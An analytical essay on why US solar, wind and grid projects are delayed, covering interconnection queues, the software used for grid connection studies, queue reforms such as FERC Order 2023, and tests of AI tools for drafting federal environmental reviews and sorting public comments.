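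Projects that nobody proposed are the hardest to count. In the Berkeley survey, 61% of solar developers said they were unlikely to attempt a project where they expected substantial opposition. If expected opposition keeps every developer out of a county, that county has no canceled projects and looks trouble-free in the data. Only 28% of the solar developers thought opposition was easy to predict before a project became public. Better forecasts could therefore reduce wasted effort, but they could also lead developers to avoid even more places.

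### One obstacle behind another

Silverman and colleagues asked 27 developers what they would do if they received their grid agreements that day. The developers said they would start building 33 projects immediately, push back the deadlines for another 54 by more than a year, and put 49 on hold. Instant grid agreements would therefore have started construction right away on only about a quarter of the projects.

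That understates the grid study's importance, because the long wait for it was one reason so many projects weren't ready. Local permits often expire after a year or two, so some developers who can't tell when the study will end don't apply for permits until they have the agreement. Several also put off buying equipment. As a result, steps that could have happened at the same time happen one after another.

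Suppose the developer of the invented 66-month solar farm from earlier waits for the grid study before applying for the 18-month county permit. The project then takes 84 months. If the grid operator can reliably finish the study in 12 months instead of 36, the developer can safely go back to doing both at once, and the project takes 54 months. Cutting 24 months from the study saves 30 months overall only if the study is predictable as well as fast, because a developer who doesn't trust the date will still wait.

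Sometimes two offices make conflicting demands of a project. One offshore wind developer complained to Silverman and colleagues that PJM wants a definite design while federal regulators want flexibility. If the developer changes the turbines during federal permitting, PJM has to decide whether the project must restart the grid-connection process. European grid operators avoid part of this problem by choosing the connection points at the start and beginning work on permits before anyone wins the contract.

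Barriers to renewable projects have also shifted over time, away from technical and economic ones, according to E3's *Renewable Siting and Permitting Policies* (2024), a consultancy's study that drew on 15 interviews. This is partly because costs have fallen. When solar panels were expensive, few developers got far enough for a county to reject their projects.

### Is federal environmental review a main brake?

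Crux, which runs a financing platform for clean energy, surveyed 50 developers and permitting professionals. In its *New survey* (2026), 94% said federal permitting or related lawsuits had at least sometimes contributed to delays or cancellations in the past year, and all said these problems had raised their costs. Crux estimates that the problems affected about 11 GW of capacity.

The percentages make permitting problems look worse than they are. Utility Dive reports that Crux deliberately looked for developers with permitting problems, so all of them had some. The share among developers Crux initially surveyed, nearly 80%, is more useful. Capacity counted as "affected" was also not necessarily lost. Among respondents with delayed projects, 46% reported delays of three to six months, 34% six months to a year, and only 8% several years.

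Defenders of the current rules can point to the Brookings finding that very few wind and solar projects face the heaviest reviews. Few of the onshore developers in the PJM survey called NEPA or other federal siting laws a significant challenge, and environmental restrictions of all kinds ranged from fourth to seventh in the Berkeley rankings.

Crux argues that developers avoid federal permitting because the process is so bad. More than 80% of its respondents choose sites to avoid it, and the better sites they pass over never appear in the data. Projects on private land can still be at risk. An Interior Department memorandum ordering extra reviews could threaten about 80 GW of them, along with 12 GW on federal land, according to a Wood Mackenzie analysis reported in Mercom India's *Permitting Risks May Hit $121 Billion US Solar, Wind Energy Investments*. That risk comes from a recent political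 decision, and repealing NEPA wouldn't necessarily remove it.

Crux is right about the missing projects, but the share of developers who avoid federal permits doesn't measure how much they lose by doing so. A solar developer who moves a few miles to avoid a wetland may lose very little, but a geothermal developer in Nevada, where the federal government owns most of the land, may have nowhere else to go. One of Crux's respondents spent three years and nearly $5 million on a geothermal project there, which stalled indefinitely because agencies disagreed about protecting sage grouse habitat. PJM's developers have less reason to complain about NEPA because they work in the eastern half of the country, where there is much less federal land.

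Federal review is therefore probably not a main obstacle to ordinary solar farms, though it can be for geothermal plants, offshore wind farms and long power lines. Federal rules may also indirectly cause some of the local conflict in the Berkeley survey, because developers who avoid federal land end up on private land, where counties usually decide.

When Crux asked survey respondents which one change they most wanted, 72% chose more predictable outcomes and 12% chose faster timelines. AI that drafts reviews more quickly mainly helps with timelines. An agency could also use AI to compare a draft decision with its earlier ones, but this would make outcomes more predictable only if the agency chose to be consistent.

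### Evidence from Italian elections

Developers' opinions can't establish how much public opposition there is. *Is local opposition taking the wind out of the energy transition?* (Daniele, de Blasio and Pasquini, 2024) examines how people voted after turbines went up in southern Italy between 2000 and 2019. Regional governments there can block wind farms, so voters angry about turbines could hold them responsible. Simply comparing towns with and without turbines could mislead, because developers may pick towns that are more receptive. Daniele and colleagues therefore used differences in wind speed, which affect where developers build but presumably have little direct effect on how people vote.

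In a preliminary study, Daniele and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of votes for right-wing regional governments, while left-wing ones gained support. The study measured votes, not delays, and its result may not hold elsewhere. They cite earlier research in Canada, where the Liberal Party lost 7 to 10 percentage points in areas that got turbines under its policy.

Still, the Italian result fits what American developers report, with about 94% agreeing that a vocal minority is more often behind the opposition. A few dozen angry people can fill a county hearing but be too few to swing an election. If that is common, some officials are turning down projects that most of their voters would accept. Officials could learn this from a good opinion poll, although developers in the Berkeley survey rated polls among their least effective tools.

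### Causes by kind of work

How much AI can help with a delay depends on the kind of work involved, and the survey categories often combine several kinds. "Grid connection", for example, includes calculating how a new plant will affect the grid, negotiating over the cost of upgrades and building them. It is the only one of the three leading causes in the Berkeley survey that involves a lot of calculation. The other two, local ordinances and community opposition, depend mostly on political decisions and negotiation.

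| Kind of work | Causes of delay or cancellation | What AI could do | What would still hold projects up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Grid studies and restudies; poor forecasts of upgrade costs; badly chosen sites | Most of the modeling and site screening | Engineers' checks; missing data |
| Drafting | Incomplete permit applications; long environmental reviews | Most of the writing and cross-checking | Field surveys; fixed comment periods; official approval |
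| Negotiation | Disputes over land, upgrade costs, power prices or payments to neighbors | Find possible deals and prepare offers | The other side has to agree |
| Physical production | Late transformers; unfinished grid upgrades; too few electricians; expensive equipment | Improve schedules, orders and designs | Factories and crews have limited capacity |
| Political decision | Restrictive zoning; refused permits; tariffs; changes to subsidies or federal policy | Predict decisions and show their effects | Officials, legislators or voters have to choose differently |

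## Can better software shorten the wait for a grid connection?

Grid connection depends heavily on calculation, so software should help more here than with the other leading causes of delay. American grid operators have been automating their connection studies since about 2024. At one operator, a study phase that used to take more than two years now takes about three months. But projects there still wait years, because the slowest steps are now those the software doesn't cover.

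The wait had been growing for years. The typical project that opened in 2008 had applied less than two years earlier, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2024), an annual survey of interconnection queues (the lists of proposed plants waiting for approval to connect). The typical wait rose to three years by 2015 and nearly five by 2023, and it is now more than five.

The queues held 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, according to the lab's figures, reported by the American Public Power Association. That is about one and a half times the capacity of every power plant now running in the United States. Solar and batteries make up roughly three-quarters of the queued capacity. Most of what is queued will never be built. Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and 75% had withdrawn. About 536 GW have a draft or signed connection agreement, though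 over 40% of projects withdraw even after signing.

### How a connection study works

Engineers start by building a computer model of the grid as they expect it to look in a few years, including the projects ahead in the queue. They add the new plants and simulate how power flows through the network. Electricity spreads over every available path, so a solar farm can overload a line a hundred miles away. They also repeat the simulation with important lines and transformers switched off one at a time, because the grid has to keep working when one of them fails.

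Wherever a line would carry too much power, they choose an upgrade, such as a thicker wire or a second transformer. They add it to the model and run the model again, since relieving one line can overload another. When no overloads remain, they estimate the cost of the upgrades and divide it among the projects that caused the overloads.

Problems start when a project withdraws. Suppose a line can carry 500 MW and already carries up to 400 MW. Three solar farms apply to connect. Farm A would add 100 MW to the line, and farms B and C would add 50 MW each. The only practical upgrade costs $40 million, and the farms share the cost in proportion to the power they add.

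| Farms still in the queue | Flow on the line | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 600 MW | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| A and B | 550 MW | $26.7 million | $13.3 million | – |
| A only | 500 MW | Nothing | – | – |

If C drops out, the others have to pay more. If B then decides that $13.3 million is too much, A no longer needs the upgrade. The engineers have to redo the study each time, and A doesn't know its final bill until it is clear who is staying.

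Real bills can be much larger. In March 2026 the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid from North Dakota to Oklahoma, sent 260 projects their first study results. The required upgrades totaled $30.2 billion, with a median of $375 per kilowatt, according to Interconnection.fyi's *SPP's Unprecedented Study Cycle* (2026). At that rate a 200-megawatt solar farm would owe $75 million, perhaps a quarter of what it costs to build. Developers had 15 business days to decide whether to stay in the queue.

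### What happened at MISO

The best-documented test of study software comes from the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), whose grid runs from Minnesota to Louisiana. MISO studies projects in large annual batches called cycles, each scheduled to take about a year. *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (Westphal, 2025) lists roughly 100 days for a first study (Phase 1), 105 for a revised one (Phase 2), 60 for a final one (Phase 3) and 108 for negotiating the agreement. Cycles were actually taking three to four years.

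Phase 1 caused much of the delay. MISO's engineers did the work by hand and spent most of their time gathering data for the model and choosing upgrades, according to the *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026), a review of the seven large American grid operators for a clean-energy trade group. The connection requests in the 2022 cycle exceeded the region's entire demand for power, and the cycle's first study had stalled indefinitely.

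MISO brought in a program called SUGAR from the Pittsburgh company Pearl Street Technologies. SUGAR builds the model, runs the simulations, picks upgrades and estimates their cost. It solves the power flow equations with methods inspired by computer chip simulation and chooses upgrades by rules that engineers wrote in advance; it isn't a language model. It can also find solutions where older programs fail. *Robust Solution of High Renewable* (2020), a set of slides about the software, gives four examples that SUGAR solved after a standard tool found no solution, all from a model of the eastern US grid with more than 75,000 connection points.

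MISO first tested SUGAR on a study that its engineers had already finished. In a letter urging six grid operators to try such tools, Rosner, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), said SUGAR had reproduced nearly two years of work in 10 days, with largely similar results. SUGAR found more than 99% of the constraints that MISO's existing software had identified.

That comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage. The two years ran from the official start of Phase 1 to its final results, according to written answers from MISO and Pearl Street published by ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers. That period therefore includes all the waiting and correcting, much of which the engineers had presumably finished before the test began.

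Results from live studies are more convincing. SUGAR got the stalled 2022 study moving, and MISO finished it in July 2025. Phase 1 of the 2023 cycle, with 351 requests, took about 90 days. MISO's *Answer of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, Inc* (2026), a filing to FERC, reports that the fastest Phase 1 study took 54 days.

### Why the cycles still ran late

Even so, MISO kept postponing the rest of the process. The trade publication RTO Insider reported delays while MISO was moving to the automated process, in *MISO's 2022 and 2023 Queue Study Cycles Delayed Again*. In January 2026 MISO pushed back its 2022, 2023 and 2025 cycles by a few months. It announced further delays every month until at least June, when Campbell and colleagues wrote that the 2021 and 2022 cycles appeared "completely stuck".

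One reason is that SUGAR handles only Phase 1. The later phases include stability studies, which test whether the grid settles down after a sudden fault, and studies of the effects on neighboring grids. MISO told ESIG it had no plans to use SUGAR in those phases, but it hoped a quick Phase 1 would leave more of the year for them.

A more serious problem is that each cycle depends on earlier ones. The model for the 2022 cycle includes the plants and upgrades from the 2021 cycle, so MISO can't finalize the model until it knows which of those projects are staying. Westphal blames the delays on projects that dropped out late from the 2019–2021 cycles, which forced restudies and held up everything behind them. The notes in MISO's *Definitive Planning Phase Schedule* attribute older delays to large and complex models, a project that withdrew after engineers had finished the restudy, a utility that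 was late with its part, and in one case "Complex queue and holiday/vacations". Better software could help with the models, but not with most of the other causes.

Fast studies can also leave some of the work for later. The utilities that own the lines may not have fully reviewed the upgrades in a Phase 1 study, and developers complain that its cost estimates are less certain than those from other tools. Developers must then decide whether to make a large payment, part of which they lose if they withdraw later. If the estimate changes in Phase 2, more of them withdraw, and MISO has to restudy the remaining projects. Developers also submit data in inconsistent forms, and MISO is changing its rules to standardize the format.

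MISO eventually asked for different rules for the old cycles too. State regulators and renewable developers supported the plan (Howland, 2026, *States, renewable developers back MISO's accelerated interconnection queue plan*), and FERC approved it in November 2026. The cycles total about 125 GW, and MISO said they would have been delayed further without the change (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

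SUGAR cut perhaps a year and a half from Phase 1, and the restudies that follow it then became the slowest step. On MISO's official timetable, even an instant Phase 1 would shorten the process only from 373 days to 273. Getting actual cycles back onto that timetable would save more time. S&P Global reports that MISO hopes to do this by the 2028 cycle.

Software could still help with the restudies. Rosner's letter mentions platforms whose makers report cutting a restudy from weeks or months to days or less. If restudies are that quick, an operator could run hundreds of them before anyone has to decide. In the example above, farm A would then know from the start that its bill could be $20 million, $26.7 million or nothing, and roughly how likely each was. Pearl Street offers software for estimating the effects of withdrawals, but MISO's version only reproduces the existing study process. That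 seems like a missed opportunity, since uncertainty about costs causes so many of the withdrawals.

### Tools at other grid operators

SPP uses software from the same company. It cut the time to build its base model from 12 weeks to two, and a new online system reduced the staff time for taking in an application from ten hours to five. In September 2025 SPP announced that it had cleared its backlog. But SPP (2026) still listed study clusters going back to 2018 as active or pending in the first quarter of 2026, so the announcement seems to have meant that SPP had caught up on the main studies, not that every project had an agreement.

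PJM has automated more of the paperwork. One of its in-house tools drafts interconnection agreements, and another divides upgrade costs among projects. PJM has largely kept to the schedule it set in 2022 for clearing its old queue, but it also hired more staff, so the software isn't the only reason.

PJM is also working with Google and Tapestry, a grid-software project at Google's parent company Alphabet, on AI for its connection process. The first task is to check applications for missing or inconsistent information, which PJM must do within 91 days. It received 811 requests by the April 2026 deadline, and 715 of them had qualified for study by August, according to *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (Wilson, 2026). PJM seems to have checked this very large batch roughly on time. It is unclear how much AI helped, because there is no comparable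 batch checked without it, and checking applications was never the longest step.

The California grid operator's new online portal handles applications, tracks studies and creates agreements. It probably saves some trouble, but no one has published how long the process took before and after the portal was introduced. A new way of deciding which projects to study made a larger difference.

### Deposits, deadlines and scores

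Applying used to be cheap, and it was often the only way to learn what a connection would cost, so developers entered several projects and kept whichever was cheapest to connect. FERC's Order 2023, issued in July 2023, is meant to discourage this. Grid operators must study projects in clusters instead of one by one and give priority to those that are ready. Developers must put down larger deposits, prove that they control their sites, and pay penalties if they withdraw. Operators also face penalties for late studies, whereas before they only had to make "reasonable efforts". They must also publish maps of spare grid capacity, so that developers can get some idea of the cost without applying.

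The order's effect is hard to isolate because nearly every operator it covers had already switched to clusters. At MISO, its requirements first apply to the 2025 cycle, so they can't explain what happened in earlier cycles.

Some operators have gone further and limited how much capacity they study at once. MISO now caps the size of each cycle, and the 2025 cycle hit its cap of about 78 GW, leaving 31 GW to wait for the next one. California scores projects on readiness, interest from buyers and fit with the state's energy plans, and studies only about one and a half times as much capacity as each zone can take. It had received 541 requests totaling 347 GW in 2023. After developers resubmitted under the new rules and California scored the projects, 145 projects totaling 68 GW went forward to study. The new rules therefore cut the capacity engineers had to study by 80%.

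SPP is about to try a more ambitious approach, planning shared upgrades in advance and charging each new plant a fixed fee per megawatt at locations where the grid has room. FERC accepted the plan in March 2026 in its *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026). SPP expects to have a signed agreement 180 days after the application window closes, compared with at least a year under its old process. In the earlier example, farm A's developer would know its main bill before applying, and whether B and C stayed would matter much less. The risk is that SPP sets the fee so high that few developers apply.

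California also deals with overloads by installing automatic controls that cut a plant's output when a particular failure occurs, which is cheaper than rebuilding a line for a rare emergency. In 2023 the state's grid operator estimated that such controls could make room for about 21 GW. They are much less common in the East, and New England sharply restricts them. AI is a promising way to search for safe combinations of these controls, although California is already finding that too many of them make the grid hard to manage.

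### Fast tracks

Several grid operators let selected projects skip the main queue. MISO opened its fast track in August 2025 for plants that a state regulator or similar authority says are needed soon. By May 2026, MISO had accepted or was checking 58 projects totaling nearly 28 GW. Of these, 25 projects totaling about 11 GW already had agreements, and another 15 were close to having them.

That is very quick by MISO's standards, and it suggests that the main queue is slow more because it studies so many projects together than because any single plant is hard to study. But operators can't simply study every project this way. MISO limits the program to 68 projects, and the more plants an operator studies separately, the more likely it is to promise the same spare capacity twice. Campbell and colleagues say that MISO already models its fast track and main queue separately, even though both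 draw on the same capacity.

Fast tracks also do less for decarbonization than you might expect from their speed. Gas plants made up about 9 of the 12 GW in MISO's first two groups. PJM ran a similar program and picked 51 projects because they could open soon. Developers have since withdrawn 28% of that capacity. Projects that skip the queue still need room on the grid, and one faced upgrade costs of up to $1.3 billion.

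Grid operators keep adding new fast-track studies. In October 2026, MISO proposed a 120-day study for data centers and other large users that bring their own power plants (Howland 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). Critics say the plan favors utilities over independent developers (Howland 2026, *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO's large load-generation study plan*).

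### Connecting first in Texas

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, mostly avoids the problem with an approach known as "connect and manage". Engineers check that a new plant can connect safely, but they don't require enough new lines to deliver its full output at all times. If the lines fill up, ERCOT tells some plants to produce less, and their owners lose the income.

In April 2026 ERCOT had 1,965 active connection requests totaling 453 GW and no backlog of studies. Its developers typically reach a connection agreement and start operating sooner than those elsewhere. They work around the step of waiting for a grid upgrade by opening the plant first and then dealing with the overload as a financial risk.

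Other regions wouldn't get the whole result by adopting the same rule. Texas has lighter permitting requirements, and it doesn't run a market that pays plants to guarantee capacity, so it has less need to prove that their power can always get through. Congestion is also a real risk for developers in Texas, who withdraw projects mainly because they expect congestion, rather than because of upgrade costs. A developer with good congestion forecasts would have a considerable advantage there, which makes Texas a better market for AI than a region where everyone waits for the same study.

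### Reordering the British queue

The United Kingdom changed the rules for staying in the grid connection queue. By 2025 more than 700 GW of projects, several times what the country could use, were waiting to connect in Great Britain, largely in order of application. The National Energy System Operator re-sorted them by whether they were ready to build and fitted the government's plan for each technology and region. In December 2025 it announced a new queue with about 283 GW of generation and storage, and most of the other projects lost their places.

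Under Britain's reform, a battery developer with land could still lose out because the plan already had enough batteries. That is harsh on the developer, but a faster study couldn't have solved the problem, because Britain had no use for most of the projects. For the reform to work, the government had to be willing to say how much of each technology it wanted. California's scores are the closest equivalent in the United States.

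### Software, rules or withdrawals?

The American queues have shrunk. They peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 and were about a fifth smaller two years later. Interconnection.fyi, a data company that works with Berkeley Lab, has a slightly different count, which shows that most of the capacity that left the queues in 2025 was withdrawn rather than built. Developers added 481 GW that year and withdrew 733 GW, nearly fifteen times the 50 GW that began operating.

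Congress cut the tax credits for wind and solar in July 2025, which may help explain why projects left the queues that year. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) finds that withdrawals were heaviest in the second half of the year. Solar, wind and storage in the queues fell by 16–19% in 2025, while gas rose by 86%. MISO's leaders blamed the tax change for their shrinking queue, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Interconnection Queue Drops to 215 GW on Tax Incentive Phaseout*.

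The tax law can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the two-year decline came in 2024, before the law passed. Texas developers faced the same law, but Order 2023 doesn't apply there. The Texas queue grew from 245 GW in 2023 to 421 GW in June 2026, according to Wilson. Solar-plus-storage projects there nearly doubled. Data centers are pushing up demand in Texas, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that stricter rules account for a good part of the decline elsewhere.

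Sometimes the two causes can't be separated. About half of MISO's 2023 cycle withdrew just before Phase 1, and MISO credits its new withdrawal penalty. But Phase 1 began in late summer 2025, only weeks after the tax law passed. The law gave developers a new reason to withdraw, and the penalty encouraged them to do it early.

Part of the decline is also misleading. PJM's queue fell from 424 GW to 31 GW largely because PJM refused new requests for more than four years while it worked through the old ones. When it reopened the queue, developers asked to connect 220 GW. The official waiting times leave out the years when the queue was closed because they are measured from the date a developer applies.

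Software did little to shrink the queues directly, but it probably brought some withdrawals forward because developers learned their costs sooner. Interconnection.fyi attributes part of the late-2025 wave of withdrawals to large clusters at MISO and SPP reaching the point where developers had to decide whether to stay in the queue. The clusters could reach that point only because the operators had finished their studies.

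Software's effect on study times is much clearer. Automation is mostly responsible for the time saved in Phase 1 at MISO and in model-building at SPP. MISO, SPP, California and Texas all signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025. But California and Texas signed the most, more than 30 GW each, and both are better known for their rules than for automated studies. In June 2026, Campbell and colleagues found "not yet strong evidence" that connections had become faster nationwide. Queues have therefore shrunk mainly because of withdrawals, with rules and the tax law both important. Software has made particular steps faster but has not yet measurably shortened the whole wait.

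### Signed but not built

A shorter wait for an agreement would also add less clean power than it seems, at least at first. The 536 GW of projects with draft or signed agreements equals almost eleven years of construction at the 2025 pace. Even if 40% withdraws, more than six years' worth would remain. In 2025, developers in California signed agreements for more than 30 GW, but the state connected just over 6.5 GW, according to its grid operator (CAISO, 2026).

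PJM tracks why signed projects miss their construction dates. Between 2023 and 2025, permits accounted for 29% of the changes to those dates, supply chains for 23%, testing for 9%, other problems on the developer's side for 28% and the grid owner for 11%. In MISO's figures, the grid owner was the largest cause, at about 40%.

Some of these delays begin in the queue. Another 11% of MISO's delays involve contracts to sell the power, which developers often have to renegotiate because the connection took so long that the old price is no longer viable. A quicker and more predictable study would prevent many of those delays, but developers would still need the grid owner's substation and the county's permit.

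## Can AI speed up environmental reviews and permits?

The US government has been building AI tools for environmental reviews and permit applications since 2023. The measured time savings are modest, even though the work is mostly reading, analysis and writing, which seem easy to speed up with AI. In one test, AI cut the time to write part of an environmental impact statement by up to about 15%. Another tool can do a first sort of public comments in minutes. Together, such savings might shorten a two-year review by about two months. Agencies seem to save much more time when they can use a shorter kind of review, or when several offices do their parts at the same time.

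### Exclusions, assessments and impact statements

NEPA requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a project before making a decision about it, such as whether to grant a permit, lease public land or lend money. The agency doesn't have to choose the greenest option. How long the study takes depends mainly on the level of review.

- A categorical exclusion is for types of action that normally have no significant effect. The agency confirms that the project fits the category, which takes days or weeks.
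- An environmental assessment is a shorter study, for projects whose effects are probably not significant or not yet known. The law allows a year and 75 pages.
- An environmental impact statement (EIS) is for projects with significant effects. The law allows two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for extraordinarily complex projects.

*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), written for the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, analyzes about 32,000 energy-related reviews. Agencies used a categorical exclusion for 91% of them.

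Many exclusions cover office tasks, research grants and other small things, while a single EIS can cover a power line hundreds of miles long, so we can't conclude that 91% of energy projects avoid a long review. The data are also limited for some important agencies, including the Army Corps of Engineers, which deals with wetlands, and the bureau that leases the seabed for offshore wind. Still, faster impact statements would affect only a small share of federal decisions.

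### The steps of an impact statement

The table follows an invented environmental impact statement (EIS) for a large geothermal plant on federal land. The EIS takes 26 months from the public notice to the final statement, the median for those finished in 2024. The number of months given to each step is a guess. Zapatka and Landau point out that poor data have kept researchers from working out which parts of a review cause the delays.

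| Step | Months | Kind of work | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the level of review | Before the notice | Analysis | An official has to decide |
| Notice and scoping (asking what to study) | 2 | Meetings and letters | People need time to respond |
| Field surveys | 10 | Fieldwork | Nesting, flowering and migration seasons |
| Analysis and drafting | 6 | Calculation and writing | Experts' checks |
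| Public comment on the draft | 1.5 | Waiting | The comment period |
| Sorting comments and revising | 3.5 | Reading and writing | Experts' checks, sometimes new studies |
| Finishing consultation and clearance | 3 | Other bodies' decisions | Other agencies and tribes |
| Decision, after the final statement | 3 | Official decision | Officials' schedules, and often a waiting period |

In practice, the steps overlap. Authors can describe the geology while biologists are still counting birds, and consultation with other agencies happens during much of the work. Formal consultation on endangered species starts only once the wildlife agencies have the information they need, and they normally have up to 135 days to complete it.

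Drafting, sorting and much of the analysis are clearly cognitive work. AI can also help plan the surveys, but a botanist who misses the flowering season may have to wait until next year.

Some of the waiting periods came from regulations that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality rescinded in April 2025. Those regulations had required at least 45 days for comments on a draft and 30 days between the final statement and the decision. Agencies now follow their own procedures, so the waits vary more.

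### How long reviews take

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements. The median time from notice to final statement was 3.2 years in 2010–2018, rose to 3.6 years in 2019 and fell to 2.2 years in 2024. A few reviews took far longer, including 15 that lasted 13 to 14 years. The council didn't subtract pauses, so some of that time may have passed while a developer looked for money or changed the design.

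Review times for energy projects differ a little from the rest. Zapatka and Landau found that impact statements took a median of 33 months for clean-energy and grid projects, but only 21 months for solar. They measured time to the final decision and used software to extract the dates from the documents, so their figures don't match the council's exactly.

Official review times can also understate how long companies wait. Alex Herrgott, who ran the federal permitting council in Trump's first term, said that agencies used to make companies spend months on studies before accepting an application as complete, and that the statistics left out this time (quoted in Soraghan, 2026, *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*). He called this a "starting block loophole" and said that agencies have stopped doing it. If so, companies may now wait less even where the official review time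 hasn't changed.

Data for 2025 and 2026 are patchy. Ted Boling, a lawyer who worked on permits in the government for decades, told Soraghan that federal agencies hadn't released enough solid data to show whether permitting had become faster overall. Herrgott said developers were reaching the draft EIS 30 to 50% sooner, but his figure is secondhand, and he runs a group that lobbies for faster permits.

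Better figures are available for gas pipelines. At the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the time between the end of the staff's environmental review and the commission's approval fell from 178 days under Biden to 102 under Trump. The Biden years were unusually slow, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Faster environmental review couldn't have saved any of those 76 days, because the count starts after the review ends.

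There is a similar delay for impact statements in general. The old rules required agencies to wait 30 days after the final impact statement before making a decision, but the median wait was 2.8 months. The statement was already finished during the extra seven or eight weeks, although officials may have spent some of that time drafting the decision.

### Testing AI on drafting

The main federal project is PermitAI, at the Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The lab's staff have collected more than 140,000 NEPA documents and built tools to search them, write new ones and process public comments.

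The laboratory also built a test of AI drafting with OpenAI. *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, describes 102 tasks that 19 experts based on parts of 22 published impact statements. Each task gave an AI agent instructions and a list of reference documents, six on average, and asked for a section such as "air quality" or "water resources". The published sections averaged about 1,300 words. AI judges scored the drafts from 1 to 5 using the experts' criteria, and the experts graded some themselves.

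| Agent | Model | Accuracy (AI judges) | Overall (AI judges) | Overall (experts, 25 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

The agents wrote clearly but often got facts wrong. A score of 3 meant a partly correct draft with some omissions or unclear points. The experts saw only the draft that the AI judges had rated best of five, so a typical draft was probably worse. But sections that experts considered harder to write didn't get lower scores, and the experts rated several of Claude Code's drafts at least as good as the published text.

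OpenAI (2026) reported that agents could save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or "up to roughly 15%" of drafting time. If five hours is 15%, a person takes about 33 hours to draft that subsection. OpenAI gives no average and doesn't explain how experts estimated the hours, so 15% is best read as the top of a rough range.

The saving is small even though the agents needed only about 8 to 14 minutes per draft, probably because an expert still has to check each number against its source and fix any errors. Acharya and colleagues report that some of Codex's drafts needed more work than writing the section without AI.

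The 15% figure is almost certainly out of date, because agents have improved a lot since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. OpenAI's announcement also refers to Codex, which the experts scored lowest, so even in 2025 a different agent might have saved more time.

The tasks were also easier than real drafting because the experts had already found the right documents and spelled out what each section should contain. Someone drafting a real EIS often has to discover that a survey is missing or that two reports disagree. OpenAI warns that models may not mention such problems unless someone asks them to check.

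### Sorting public comments

A controversial project can attract thousands of letters. Agency staff mark the passages that raise a real issue, sort them into categories such as "cultural resources" or "terrestrial ecology", and write responses. PermitAI's tool for this, CommentNEPA, summarizes each letter, lists the concerns in it with supporting quotations, and assigns those concerns to categories.

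Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's slides on its *PermitAI* project list average time savings of 94% and a speed of more than 2,500 comments an hour. The figures appear under feedback from testers, with no explanation of what was timed or whether the 94% includes checking the results.

A published test gives more detail about quality but none about time. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) compares CommentNEPA's results on 1,616 letters from four past reviews with the work of the original staff. The software picked out only 23% of the sentences the staff had marked, although the staff had marked 74% of the sentences it picked. It found about half of the categories the staff had assigned to each letter.

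The 23% looks worse than it is. In one letter about a federal plan for solar power, the staff marked the entire text as a comment on the preferred option, while CommentNEPA quoted a few sentences that made the same point. The missed categories are more worrying, because the agency may never answer a concern that nobody has recorded. CommentNEPA also picked a smaller share of the marked sentences in longer letters, which probably include many detailed technical objections.

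Raab and colleagues ran the tool without the expert feedback it was designed to learn from, and newer models would probably do better. A 94% saving is therefore believable for a first sort of the letters, but not for the whole step if someone has to read them all again.

Sorting may not take many months. The solar plan attracted 1,198 letters. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in five weeks, or five people could in one week. AI would save nearly 200 hours of dull work, but the agency could already have saved most of the calendar time by assigning more people.

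### What the savings mean for a two-year review

How much a drafting tool shortens a review depends on how much of the review time is spent drafting. The table assumes a 24-month review in which no other work happens during drafting, so it shows the most time each tool could save.

| Share of the review spent drafting | 15% less drafting time | Half the drafting time | Instant drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
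| 25% | 0.9 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 1.8 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 2.7 months | 9 months | 18 months |

In the 26-month geothermal review, cutting the six months of analysis and drafting by 15% would save about four weeks. If sorting comments takes one of the three and a half months after the comment period, cutting that time by 94% would save another four weeks. The review would then take a little over 24 months, about 7% less. If AI did all the analysis, drafting, sorting and revising instantly and without errors, the review would still take 16.5 months.

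Even that wouldn't bring the plant's opening forward if a slower grid study were on the critical path.

However, calculations like these could badly understate AI's effect if the main problem is a shortage of staff. If an agency biologist takes two weeks to read each draft and has ten others to read before the developer's, halving the reading time shortens the developer's wait by 11 weeks, not just the one week saved on the developer's own draft.

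Federal agencies have been losing staff while trying to approve projects faster. Mondaq's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* describes the Interior Department's AI program as partly a response to this strain. AI could replace some of the missing labor, but the department also needs experienced people to catch errors in drafts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that good permitting requires Congress to fund more agency capacity. Without that funding, AI may do no more than keep waits from getting longer.

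### Errors and invented citations

Agencies have already received AI-written reports with invented citations, references to the wrong regulations and generic text that could describe almost any site. Software can catch many invented citations by checking whether the cited document exists. A real citation attached to the wrong claim, or one valley's acreage given for another, is much harder to catch. The experts who graded the drafting test found recurring problems with citations and the use of data, and also with geographic detail in Gemini's drafts.

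One serious error can lose more time than AI saves. Suppose AI takes two months off every review, but a mistake that leads a court to reject an environmental impact statement adds two years. If using AI causes one extra mistake of this kind in every twelve reviews, the average saving is zero. *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025) discusses whether courts will accept reviews written by AI, which is still uncertain.

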